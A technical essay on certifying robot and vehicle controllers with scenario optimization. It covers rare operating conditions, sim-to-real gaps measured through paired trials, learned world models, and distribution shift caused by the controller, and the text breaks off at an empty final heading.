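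Researchers in 2026 studied whether training finds the best average controller. Fujinami and colleagues prove that it does for controllers with memory. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, prove that it does when training draws new systems at every step. They also found that this gave better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed set of systems. Both theorems require a stabilizing controller to start from and systems that hardly differ. For example, if a one-dimensional system has parameters of norm 1 and an optimal cost of 2, Nguyen-Le and Matni's theorem allows the parameters to vary by only about 3 × 10⁻⁷. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it excludes any range a roboticist would use. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear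 Quadratic Systems*, choose each training step so that every sampled system stays stable, but this does not guarantee stability for systems outside the sample.

### Training on one distribution and certifying on another

In training, any distribution will do if it produces a good controller. Engineers can exaggerate the variation, as Tobin and colleagues did with textures, or narrow it when too much randomization makes transfer worse, as it did in experiments cited in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025). In certification, the distribution is part of the claim, because the failure rate applies only to conditions drawn from it. A failure rate over random checker patterns would be valid for those patterns, but robots aren't deployed in such surroundings, so it need not match the failure rate in deployment.

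A controller that meets a safety limit on average over randomized simulators may exceed it on the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) used domain randomization to train controllers for a model race car and a four-legged robot, with a limit on the average safety cost. The controllers met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. The paper then added a penalty wherever the randomized simulators predicted different next states, and the new controllers met the limit on both real machines. However, five trials on the car and ten on the robot are too few to certify a low failure rate.

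A team can therefore train a controller however it likes, then specify a separate distribution for certification and test the finished controller on fresh scenarios drawn from it.

### Operational domains and field data

A certification distribution needs a boundary. In automated driving, manufacturers set one by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The draft rules emphasized defining this domain and required manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

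An operational domain defines which scenarios are included, but not how often each occurs. One fleet may encounter rain on 5 percent of its trips, and another with the same domain on 40 percent. The domain also doesn't specify what happens outside it. If a vehicle leaves its domain on 1 percent of trips and fails on at most 5 percent of the others, its overall failure rate can be as high as 5.95 percent.

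Field data can supply the frequencies if the records come from the stated domain. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study how to fit a distribution over simulator parameters to recorded data. They prove that with enough data the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameter values, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and no other distribution explains the data equally well. Because they assume a single real system, the fitted distribution is a good basis for training a controller for that system, but it cannot describe how a fleet of machines varies.

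### Rare conditions in a mixture

Designers often build the distribution as a mixture, with a weight w_k for each condition, such as dry, wet or icy roads, and a distribution P_k of scenarios within it. Let V_k be the violation probability under P_k. The overall violation probability is the weighted average, and since no term is negative,

$$w_k V_k(x) \le \sum_j w_j V_j(x) = V(x) \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_k(x) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w_k}.$$

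The transfer bound of Chen and colleagues uses the same arithmetic. If icy roads have weight 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The controller could fail on every icy road and on about 3 percent of the others and still meet its certificate. The limit cannot be improved without further information, because all the failures may occur in one condition.

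The certificate therefore bounds a condition's failure rate meaningfully only if the condition's weight is above ε. To guarantee an icy-road failure rate of at most 0.05 when icy roads have a weight of 0.02, the designer has to certify an overall ε of 0.001, which takes 47,632 scenarios by the simple formula instead of 953.

The less demanding remedy is to give each condition a minimum weight in the sampling distribution, whatever its real frequency. With five conditions weighted at 0.2 each, the original 953 scenarios bound every V_k by 0.25, and 4,764 scenarios lower that bound to 0.05. The overall V then refers to the artificial mixture, but the bounds on the V_k hold however often each condition really occurs.

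### Separate guarantees and families of distributions

The designer can also drop the weights and draw a fixed number of scenarios from each condition. If the program is convex, the original theorem applies to each condition separately, with the scenarios from the other conditions held fixed as ordinary constraints. With 953 scenarios from each of five conditions, the probability that any V_k exceeds 0.05 is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. The total of 4,765 scenarios is almost the same as for the equal mixture. If every V_k is at most 0.05, their weighted average is too, so the bound holds however often each condition occurs. It still depends on the distribution within each condition, and can fail if the "icy" scenarios underrepresent a kind of ice that occurs in deployment.

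The same method works for competing distributions over one quantity. The two engineers who disagreed about the joint could draw 953 values with c uniform and 953 with 1/c uniform, and design one controller for all of them. The violation probability is then at most 0.05 under both distributions. It is also at most 0.062 if the logarithm of c is uniform, because that density never exceeds 1.24 times the average of the other two. The set of distributions can also include deliberately harsh ones, which Cheng and colleagues call "adverse but plausible".

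### Stated priors and worst-case sets

Supporters of a stated prior argue that it makes the designer's judgment explicit. Anyone can read the ranges and weights, object to them and repeat the calculation, and operators can count how often each condition occurs in a fleet in service. Supporters also object that worst-case design ignores frequency and can reject a controller because of combinations of conditions that almost never occur. Lagoa and Barmish compare such combinations to icicles, which reach far towards the nominal point but take up little space.

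Lagoa and Barmish also describe the opposite view, held by the "robustician", who distrusts any simulation result when the distribution behind it is unavailable. The joint example supports this complaint, since the failure probability was 4.4 or 31.7 percent depending on whether the distribution was chosen for c or for 1/c. A worst-case set does not have this problem, because c between 0.1 and 1 is the same set as 1/c between 1 and 10, and the controller fails somewhere in it either way. But somebody still has to choose the limits of the set, and raising the lower limit on c from 0.10 to 0.14 changes the classification of the same controller from unsafe to safe.

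A prior over operating conditions can be checked only in part. Service records can correct the weight for rain within weeks, but they can correct the weight for a one-in-a-million condition only after millions of trips. If the controller always fails in that condition, the data for the correction come from accidents. The case for a separate guarantee or a worst-case requirement is much stronger for such conditions, even if the prior was chosen honestly.

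## Scenarios generated by a simulator

After choosing a distribution over operating conditions, a team usually draws scenarios from it in a simulator, which also computes how the controller would perform in each one. Engineers call any difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The term covers two errors that need different fixes. A simulator can draw situations with the wrong frequencies, and it can compute the wrong outcome for a given situation.

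Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The simulator makes a frequency error if floors are wet in 2 percent of its scenarios but 10 percent of real ones. If the controller fails on 30 percent of wet floors and never on dry ones, its failure rate is 0.6 percent in simulation and 3 percent in use, even if the simulator computes every stop perfectly. Even with the right frequencies, the simulator can make an outcome error, for example if the simulated brakes respond at once while the real ones take 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s the real robot travels 20 cm further, so a run that ends 15 cm short of the obstacle in simulation ends in a collision in use.

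Neither error shrinks as the sample grows. With a million simulated scenarios instead of 953, the simple formula lowers the certified violation probability in the running example from 0.05 to about 0.00005. But the simulated floors are still wet only 2 percent of the time, and the real brakes still respond late. Optimization can make an outcome error more damaging, because it increases speed and reduces spare clearance until the simulated robot barely stops in time in the hardest scenarios.

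Whether a simulator's error is a frequency error or an outcome error depends on what a scenario includes. A wrong friction coefficient is a frequency error if friction is part of δ, and an outcome error if a programmer fixed its value in the code. Randomizing a simulator parameter therefore turns an outcome error into a frequency error, for which the earlier bounds on distribution shift are available. Campi and colleagues give simulated design data as an example use of their margin method. But the method uses the same constraint function f in design and deployment, so it doesn't cover a brake delay that is missing from f.

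### A margin for wrong outcomes

Let m_sim(x, δ) be the smallest clearance during a simulated run and m_real(x, δ) the smallest clearance in the corresponding real run, with negative values for collisions. Suppose the simulated margin exceeds the real one by more than a tolerance e with probability at most η:

$$P\{m_{\text{sim}}(x,\delta) - m_{\text{real}}(x,\delta) > e\} \le \eta.$$

The designer then requires a simulated margin of at least e, instead of zero, in every sampled scenario. Subtracting a constant from the margin does not affect convexity, so the scenario theorem still applies and gives P{m_sim(x\*, δ) < e} ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β.

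Now consider a real run that fails, so that m_real is negative. Either the simulated margin was below e, or it was at least e and therefore exceeded the real margin by more than e. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P\{m_{\text{real}}(x^*,\delta) < 0\} \le \varepsilon + \eta.$$

Only optimistic errors count towards η. A simulator that is too pessimistic reduces performance but not safety. If the simulator also draws scenarios with the wrong frequencies, at a total variation distance t from the deployment distribution, the bound becomes ε + t + η, provided that η is defined under the deployment distribution.

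To estimate η, engineers run the controller in n real scenarios, reproduce each one in the simulator and count the pairs whose gap exceeds e. The probability that all n gaps stay within e is (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−ηn). If none of 100 pairs exceeds e, engineers can set this bound to 0.01 and conclude with 99 percent confidence that η is at most about 0.046 (0.045 if they use (1 − η)ⁿ directly). A single exceedance among the 100 raises the limit to about 0.065.

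In the running example, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.046 add up to 0.096, almost twice the intended risk. Simulated scenarios are easy to generate, so it is better to make ε small and leave most of the allowed risk for η. Setting ε = 0.004 brings the total back to 0.05. This requires the same 100 pairs and, by the simple formula, 11,908 simulated scenarios. The overall confidence is about 99 percent, because the 1 percent chance that the pairs are misleading is far larger than β.

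If none of the 100 real runs failed, they would be enough to certify a failure rate of at most 0.046 without a simulator. The simulator is useful when the gap is more stable than the failure rate. If the robot moves to a warehouse with narrower aisles, the old count of real failures is a poor guide to the new site, but the brakes are as slow as before. Engineers can rerun the simulator with the new aisles and keep e and η, if they have good reason to think that the gaps are distributed in the same way at both sites.

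### What the paired trials must satisfy

The real scenarios have to be independent draws from the distribution the claim refers to. Engineers must not tune the simulator on the same pairs. They should count an aborted run as an exceedance, since aborted runs may well be the ones that went wrong. The margins have to describe whole runs, because small errors in each step can add up.

The pairs must also be collected with the certified controller, because the gap depends on which states that controller visits. If a controller brakes too gently to make the wheels slip, pairs collected with it contain no evidence about the simulator's tyre model. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained 45 controllers for each of two simulated walking and running tasks and compared each controller's score in the task with its score in a learned model of the task.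 When two controllers started from the same conditions and ran for 500 steps, the average correlation between the model's errors on them was only 0.007 in one task and 0.090 in the other. Ariq and Ahmad explain that the controllers soon produce different trajectories, on which the model makes different errors.

The designer needs e to compute the controller but can't measure e until the controller exists. The designer can guess e, design the controller and then run the pairs. Alternatively, the designer can finish the controller first, run the pairs, set e to the largest gap observed, and test the controller on fresh simulated scenarios to bound the probability of a margin below e. Choosing the largest gap is a scenario program with one decision variable, so the limit (1 − η)ⁿ still holds. This procedure also works for a neural network.

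The simulated run need not match the real one perfectly. If nobody recorded the wind during a real trial, the engineers can draw a wind at random for the paired simulated run. The derivation holds for any pairing in which the simulated runs follow the same distribution as those used for ε. A poor match only widens the gaps, so the designer must choose a larger e.

### Measuring the gap one step at a time

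In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, an early use of scenario programs for this purpose, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap before designing the controller. They worked with small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a test facility at Georgia Tech, and with a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point that moves forward and turns. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and measured how far its next state was from the model's prediction.

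The largest of 600 such errors for the wheeled robots was 0.198. The scenario theorem with one variable implies, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99.5 percent of further errors from the same procedure would be smaller. For the four-legged robot, 100 observations gave 97 percent at the same confidence. Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances up to the measured size to the model and searched for controllers that were safe in at least 99 percent of simulated runs. On hardware, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded without further tuning.

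The guarantee for the model covers a single step under random commands, but the simulated tasks lasted up to 200 steps under a specific controller. If each step had a 0.5 percent chance of an error above 0.198, independently of the others, 63 percent of 200-step runs would contain at least one. Such an error would not necessarily cause a collision, but it would take the robot outside the model used for verification. The added disturbances were also independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel out, whereas a constant slight pull to the left adds up. The hardware runs are encouraging but few. At 95 percent confidence, 40 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 percent, and 10 successes with a rate of up to 26 percent.

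Later work let the gap depend on the robot's state and command, but initially assumed that the same state and command always produce the same result. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested a controller designed on that assumption in a detailed simulator with random sensor and motor errors. Of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, 44 ended in a collision. Their own method estimates the average gap at each state from repeated runs. However, it compares a simple model with the detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality, so the gap between that simulator and the hardware still has to be measured.

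### Correcting a simulated average with real trials

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's estimate instead of adding a safety margin to it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Let F be the score of a simulated run and Y the score of the matching real run. With N additional simulated runs and n pairs, the estimate of the average real score is

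$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j' \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i),$$

where F′ refers to the additional runs. If 2 percent of 10,000 simulated runs fail, and 100 pairs contain four real failures and three simulated ones, the corrected failure rate is 3 percent. The correction removes the simulator's average error however large it is, but it is itself uncertain because it rests on only n pairs.

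Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each run between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, and used 60 pairs to compute 90 percent confidence intervals for the average score. For one controller, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding 700 simulated runs reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that matching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25 percent more hardware effort. For a second controller, with a correlation of 0.59, they saved over 20 percent of the real trials.

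The simulator stopped helping when Badithela and colleagues tested the second controller from three starting positions instead of four. The controller did well from all three in reality, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. The correlation between real and simulated scores fell to about −0.05, and no amount of simulation narrowed the interval. In general, the simulator helps only if the differences Y − F vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation without extra hardware trials by averaging each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions.

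The method corrects errors in simulated outcomes but assumes the scenario frequencies are right, because the additional simulated runs must come from the same distribution as the paired real and simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and added more than 2,100 from a public collection of 3D models, after removing those unlike anything in the real set. They acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. If the added models are easier to grasp than real objects, the corrected average is too high.

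The correction also does not make very low failure rates practical to guarantee. Even if real and simulated outcomes agree in all 100 pairs, real failures that the simulator misses could still occur in up to 4.6 percent of runs. This figure is the earlier limit on η with a tolerance of zero.

### Refuting a digital twin from records

Many organizations have years of operating records but can't run experiments, so they may check a digital twin by comparing its output with those records. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* that records alone can refute a twin but not prove it correct. They call a twin correct if, for every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would if someone took those actions.

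A twin is hard to check because nobody observes the outcome of an action that nobody took. Suppose 70 percent of recorded patients received a drug and 80 percent of those recovered. The other 30 percent might all have recovered on the drug, or none of them might have. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been between 56 and 86 percent. A twin that predicts 95 percent is wrong because its prediction is outside this range. Twins that predict 60 and 80 percent both fall within it, but at most one of them is right, and more records of the same kind would not show which, if either, is right.

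One can narrow the range by assuming that the records contain everything that influenced the choice of treatment. This is often false for doctors, who notice things they don't write down. Similarly, if drivers avoid hard braking whenever they see ice, and the log doesn't mention ice, hard braking will look safer in the log than it is. A log from an automatic controller is easier to interpret, because the controller acts only on measurements that engineers can record. Paired trials avoid the problem because the certified controller chooses the actions.

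Cornish and colleagues derived a more informative version of these ranges and used it to test Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, on intensive-care patients with sepsis. They chose 1,442 hypotheses using 583 patient records, then tested them by comparing another 11,094 records with 26,115 simulated patients. They rejected hypotheses about 10 physiological quantities, while keeping the probability of any false rejection below 5 percent. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride levels and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose.

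Comparing averages directly would have been misleading. In one pair of cases, the test refuted the simulated bicarbonate level that was closer to the records, not the one further away. Developers can also use a refutation to identify which output is wrong and under which treatment. But the test assumes that patients at deployment resemble those in the records, so a twin that the test doesn't refute may still fail at another hospital.

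### Learned world models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested robots inside learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Nobody has to model objects and materials by hand, and an edited photograph is enough to start a new scenario. Both kinds of error remain, because whoever edits the photographs decides how often each kind of scene occurs, and the network may predict the wrong outcome for a scene.

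Success rates in these models are often wrong, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared eight versions of a robot controller in a video model and in more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), by contrast, both models made the tasks easier than they were for real robots.

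World models seem to overestimate bad controllers the most. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a standard world model that showed robots completing tasks after they had failed to grasp the object. An improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that overestimates were largest for the weaker versions of a controller, which made good and bad versions look more alike. Both papers used a conventional simulator as the reference, so their figures don't include that simulator's own errors.

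Some models' predictions agree closely with results from real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), changing the training raised the average correlation across four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885. But correlation is the wrong measure for a safety limit, because a model that predicts half the real failure rate for every controller still correlates perfectly with reality. Ninety runs per controller are also too few to show whether a model correctly predicts a failure rate of 1 percent.

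A simulator can estimate success rates accurately and still get the outcomes of individual runs wrong. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compares 105 real runs by seven controllers with generated videos of the same runs. The average error in a controller's success rate was only 4.76 percentage points. The reported percentages imply that 9 runs succeeded in reality and 10 in the videos, but that just 3 succeeded in both. The real robot therefore failed in 7 runs that succeeded in the videos, or 6.7 percent of all runs. These 7 runs count towards η, but they barely affect the overall success rate because 6 real successes were shown as failures in the videos.

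Errors near the edge of failure matter most for a scenario program, because its solution often lies there. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a controller's success rate in a conventional simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. The models understated the change in 95.2 percent of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced the success rate in the simulator from 100 percent to zero. Only two of the models predicted any decline, and both put it at 20 percentage points. Across controllers, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, while repeating the simulator runs gave a correlation of 0.942.

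Realistic images are not a reliable sign that a simulator is accurate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with real robots on eight tasks and found that a model's usefulness for evaluation depended mainly on whether its video kept following the robot's actions over long runs.

World models may still be good enough for choosing between controllers. A model that underestimates every controller by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In the experiments by Ariq and Ahmad, the rankings were close to the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.962 and 0.800. Training the controllers further inside the model worked much less well. After 500 additional steps, their average score in the actual task fell by 22 points in one task and 28 in the other, on scales where the original controllers scored between about 24 and 171. This drop is another reason to collect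 the pairs after the design is complete.

### Deciding how far to trust a simulator

Testing a robot in simulation takes less human work than testing it in the real world, covers more conditions and is safer. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of one robot controller in which 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of human work. A simulator can run as many scenarios overnight, including combinations of conditions that a test team might not encounter for years. It can also show what happens when a person reaches into the robot's workspace, without putting anyone at risk. In simulation, the Gemini Robotics team found that a controller closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and then reproduced the behaviour with real props.

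A simulator cannot sample a failure that its equations leave out. If it doesn't model brakes overheating, even a million simulated descents will include no overheated brakes. Learned models can fail in less predictable ways. In one of the Gemini Robotics team's videos, a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another.

The failure rate a team wants to claim partly determines which side is right about its system. For a claim of 5 percent, 100 pairs and a large simulated sample are enough. For 0.1 percent, η alone would require about 4,600 pairs without an exceedance, and a team that can run that many could test the controller directly. Below that level, trust in the simulator must come mostly from knowledge of the physics, and the paired trials can only reveal large mistakes.

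Engineers can also recreate the conditions of each known real failure and check whether the simulated robot fails too. If it fails in all 20 of 20 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the simulator misses at most 14 percent of such failures, as long as future failures resemble past ones. A failure that doesn't reappear is more informative, because it points to something the simulator leaves out. Engineers should also run extra pairs where the simulated margin is smallest, but keep them out of the estimate of η because they are not a random sample. If the gaps there are much larger than elsewhere, the simulator is least accurate in the scenarios that determine the design, and more of the evidence has to come from real runs.

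## Distribution shift caused by the controller itself

A recorded run shows what happened under the controller running at the time. If a new controller would have encountered different situations, the recordings come from the wrong distribution, and more such recordings or more accurate equipment would not correct this. Whether this happens depends mainly on what a scenario contains.

### What the controller can and cannot change

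Suppose a drone has to cross a windy yard, and each scenario is a starting position and a sequence of gusts, neither of which the drone influences. To compare two controllers, the designer runs both on the same scenarios, and f(x, δ) computes where each one flies. The flight paths differ, but P stays the same, so the scenario theorem applies unchanged.

Suppose each scenario is a logged encounter between a delivery vehicle and a pedestrian. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* that a pedestrian may slow down or change direction when a vehicle approaches. A vehicle that braked earlier would have produced different logs. The distribution of scenarios therefore depends on the choice of controller x, and we write it as P_x.

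Designers can sometimes turn the second case into the first. They include in the scenario only attributes the pedestrian has before the encounter, such as destination, walking speed and patience, and let a simulator compute the reaction. P is then fixed again, but the reaction model becomes part of f. Any mistake in that model is an outcome error, which needs a tolerance and paired real runs.

### The cost of moving to a new decision

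Let V_x(y) be the probability that decision y fails in a scenario drawn from P_x. A design based on data gathered under x certifies V_x(y) ≤ ε, but once y is in use its failure rate is V_y(y). Assume that the probability of any failure event changes by at most L per unit of change in the decision. Then

$$V_y(y) \le V_x(y) + L\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

This is the total variation bound with a distance of L‖x − y‖, so the loss again falls on ε.

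Suppose customers send heavier parcels to a robot with a higher rated load. At a rated load of x kg, parcel weights are spread evenly between 0 and 5 + x/2 kg. The current rating is 5 kg, so parcels weigh up to 7.5 kg, and the company raises the rating to 7.125 kg, which only 5 percent of current parcels exceed. Customers then send parcels of up to 8.56 kg, and 16.8 percent of parcels exceed the new rating. For rated loads of 5 kg or more, L is 1/15 per kilogram, so the bound is 0.05 + 2.125/15, or about 0.19.

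A designer who knows L can limit the step in advance. The constraint ‖y − x‖ ≤ D is convex, so the scenario program can include it, but the program must then meet the stricter risk level ε − LD. If the redesign returns the old decision, y = x and the extra term vanishes. Such a decision is a fixed point, and its certificate applies to the distribution it produces.

Logs from a single controller provide no information about L, because they contain no change of decision. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating such constants from operating data or deriving them from physical limits on how people move. They also warn that a pedestrian at a crossing may switch abruptly from yielding to walking. Near such a switch, a small change in the vehicle's approach can greatly change the probability of a collision, so a valid L is large.

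Their own method divides the possible situations, including the vehicle's planned commands, into regions and assumes that the distribution of the prediction error changes by at most L per unit of distance within a region. If a region has diameter Δ, a new controller can shift the error distribution there by at most LΔ, however different it is from the old one. To keep the error rate below 5 percent when LΔ is 0.02, the planner allows for the 97th percentile of the recorded errors instead of the 95th. In simulations with several pedestrians, more than 99.5 percent of runs succeeded. However, the method needs enough data in every region, and halving the regions' diameter in ten dimensions multiplies their number by 1,024.

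If a new controller moves every trajectory slightly, the total variation distance can be 1 even for a tiny change. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, instead assume that the Wasserstein distance between P_x and P_y is at most s‖x − y‖ for some constant s. The margin inequality then gives

$$V_y(y) \le V_{x,R}(y) + \frac{s\,\lVert x-y\rVert}{R},$$

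where V_{x,R}(y) is the probability under P_x that a scenario lies within R of a failure.

### Performative scenario optimization

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, build a theory around the fixed point. They define a performative solution as a decision x* that is the cheapest one meeting the chance constraint under its own distribution:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_y \{c(y) : V_{x^*}(y) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

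A performative solution need not be the best decision overall. Jia and colleagues distinguish a stable decision, which is optimal for the distribution it causes, from an optimal one, which has the lowest cost once its effect on the distribution is counted. For example, a gentle vehicle may be the optimal choice without being stable. Suppose pedestrians wait at the kerb as long as vehicles approach gently. Logs from a gentle vehicle then show an empty road, so a redesign based on those logs makes the vehicle faster, and pedestrians stop waiting.

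Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a performative solution exists. The best responses to a decision x are the decisions with the lowest objective value among those acceptable under P_x. If these sets of best responses are nonempty and convex and vary without sudden jumps, the theorem says that some decision is a best response to itself. Zhu and Han do not check that the sets are convex, and with a non-convex constraint they may not be. For example, a robot may prefer the middle of a corridor but have to keep its distance from a person who drifts towards whichever side the robot uses. If the robot usually keeps right, its best response is to keep left, and vice versa. If it usually drives in the middle, the person stands there too, and the best responses are left and right, so no position is a best response to itself. This problem does not arise if each decision has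 only one best response, which varies continuously with the decision.

Zhu and Han find the solution by repeating the redesign. If changing the old decision by one unit changes the best response by at most K < 1, the map from old decision to best response is a contraction, and each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most K. K is small when the controller has little influence on the distribution and the cost function is strongly curved. In the parcel example, the best response to x is 0.95(5 + x/2), so K is 0.475 and the solution is 9.05 kg. Starting from 5 kg, the rated load is within 0.1 kg of the solution after five redesigns.

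In the meantime, customers are worse off, because each new rating meets the 5 percent limit only for the parcels used to set it. The actual failure rates are 16.8, 10.3, 7.4, 6.1 and 5.5 percent. If the company starts with a cautious 10 kg and works downwards, the failure rate stays below 5 percent at every rating, because a lower rating attracts lighter parcels. A company that knows which way customers will respond can therefore choose a safe side to start from.

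### Why more scenarios lead to a different solution

In practice nobody knows P_x exactly, so in round t Zhu and Han draw N_t fresh scenarios from the current distribution and solve an ordinary scenario program. They prove that the decisions converge to the performative solution with probability 1, and state that growing N_t in proportion to d + ln t is enough. Their proof assumes that the scenario solution approaches the chance-constrained solution as N grows (Assumption 7).

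This assumption generally fails for the program they define. The program enforces every sampled constraint, and a decision with failure probability p satisfies N independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero as N grows for any positive p. Adding scenarios therefore moves the solution towards the decision with the best objective value among those that practically never fail. In the parcel example, the heaviest of many sampled parcels approaches 5 + x/2 kg, not 95 percent of it. Repeated redesign therefore approaches 10 kg, where no parcel is too heavy, rather than 9.05 kg.

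Zhu and Han justify the assumption partly by the scenario theorem, which guarantees with high probability that the violation probability is at most ε. This is only an upper bound, and nothing in the program forces the violation probability to reach the allowed 5 percent. If the cost is, say, the square of the rated load, the parcel example satisfies their other conditions but not Assumption 7, so the assumption does not follow from them.

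A logarithmic schedule also grows too slowly for the rated load to settle at 10 kg. With N_t = 100 ln t, the heaviest sampled parcel is infinitely often at least 0.9 percent lighter than the maximum, so the rating keeps dropping to 9.91 kg or less. The rating would settle if N_t grew in proportion to (ln t)².

The limit is more cautious than the chance constraint requires, which is safe but can be expensive. If the weights had no upper bound, no rating would cover them all and the program would eventually have no solution. The designer can aim for 5 percent by allowing 5 percent of the scenarios in a growing sample to violate the constraint. For parcels, this means setting the rating at the 95th percentile of weight, but in general it requires a binary variable for each scenario.

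Zhu and Han illustrate their method by simulating a filter for harmful prompts to a language model. They retrain the filter repeatedly as attackers adapt to it.

### Guarantees that arrive at the end

Several groups have studied the same feedback in controllers that rely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to set a limit for the next one. Given 999 past errors, for example, a new error from the same distribution exceeds the 900th smallest with probability at most 10 percent. A planner can use that 900th error as extra distance from another vehicle's predicted position. But the extra distance changes how the controlled vehicle drives, the other vehicle reacts, and the errors no longer come from the same distribution.

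In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrate the safety distance until the distribution stops shifting. In each round they drive with the current distance, record new errors, compute a new distance and move most of the way towards it. They stop when the distance hardly changes. The process converges if the sensitivity of the trajectory distribution to the safety distance, multiplied by the sensitivity of the calibrated distance to that distribution, is less than 1.

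They argue that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be much larger because a percentile can jump. Suppose 90.5 percent of errors are 1 m and the rest are 5 m, so the 90th percentile is 1 m. If 1 percent of all errors then grow from 1 m to 5 m, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.04 m, but the 90th percentile rises by 4 m, so the sensitivity is 4 / 0.04 = 100.

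Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles with crossing paths and compared their recalibration method with a single calibration that used the same total number of trajectories. With two vehicles and an allowed error rate of 15 percent, the single calibration was far too cautious. Only 0.30 percent of predictions missed by more than the safety distance, but the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, so only 90.5 percent of runs succeeded. With recalibration, 12.35 percent of predictions missed by more than the safety distance, and 96.5 percent of runs succeeded.

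With three vehicles and a limit of 10 percent, 40.40 percent of predictions missed by more than the safety distance under the single calibration. Recalibration reduced this to 11.03 percent, still slightly above the limit, and adding retraining of the predictor in every round reduced it to 7.10 percent. The same kind of shift made the single calibration too cautious in one experiment and too optimistic in the other, so a designer can't assume that ignoring the shift is safe.

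The guarantee holds only at the fixed point, so the early rounds have no guarantee. The stopping rule shows only that the last step was small, which doesn't establish that the procedure has reached the fixed point. In the three-vehicle experiment, the safety distances started to change again when Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating without retraining for longer. They take this as a sign that the fixed point is unstable.

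In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do not use a fixed point. They simulated a car overtaking another on a two-way road. An ordinary controller drives until a learned estimate of future safety, minus a calibrated allowance, falls to zero, and then a learned backup policy takes over. They calibrated the allowance on runs where the switching rule did not include it, and they acknowledge that the calibration may not hold for the deployed controller, which does use it.

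A larger allowance did not always make the car safer. Of the five backup policies, the one with the largest allowance also had the worst violation rate, 22 percent of 50 runs. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this partly to early switching, which put the policy in charge in situations that were rare in its training. Combining all five policies reduced violations to 4 percent, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary controller alone. With only 50 runs, the true rate for the combination could be as high as 12 percent at 95 percent confidence.

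To get the actual guarantee, they freeze the finished controller, run it from N fresh starting states and count the failures k. They state that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For a fixed controller, that probability has no distribution without a prior, but the percentiles of this Beta distribution are the standard exact confidence limits for a proportion, so the bounds are correct. This guarantee doesn't require L or contraction, because the runs come from the distribution that the finished controller produces.

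### Guarantees for every round

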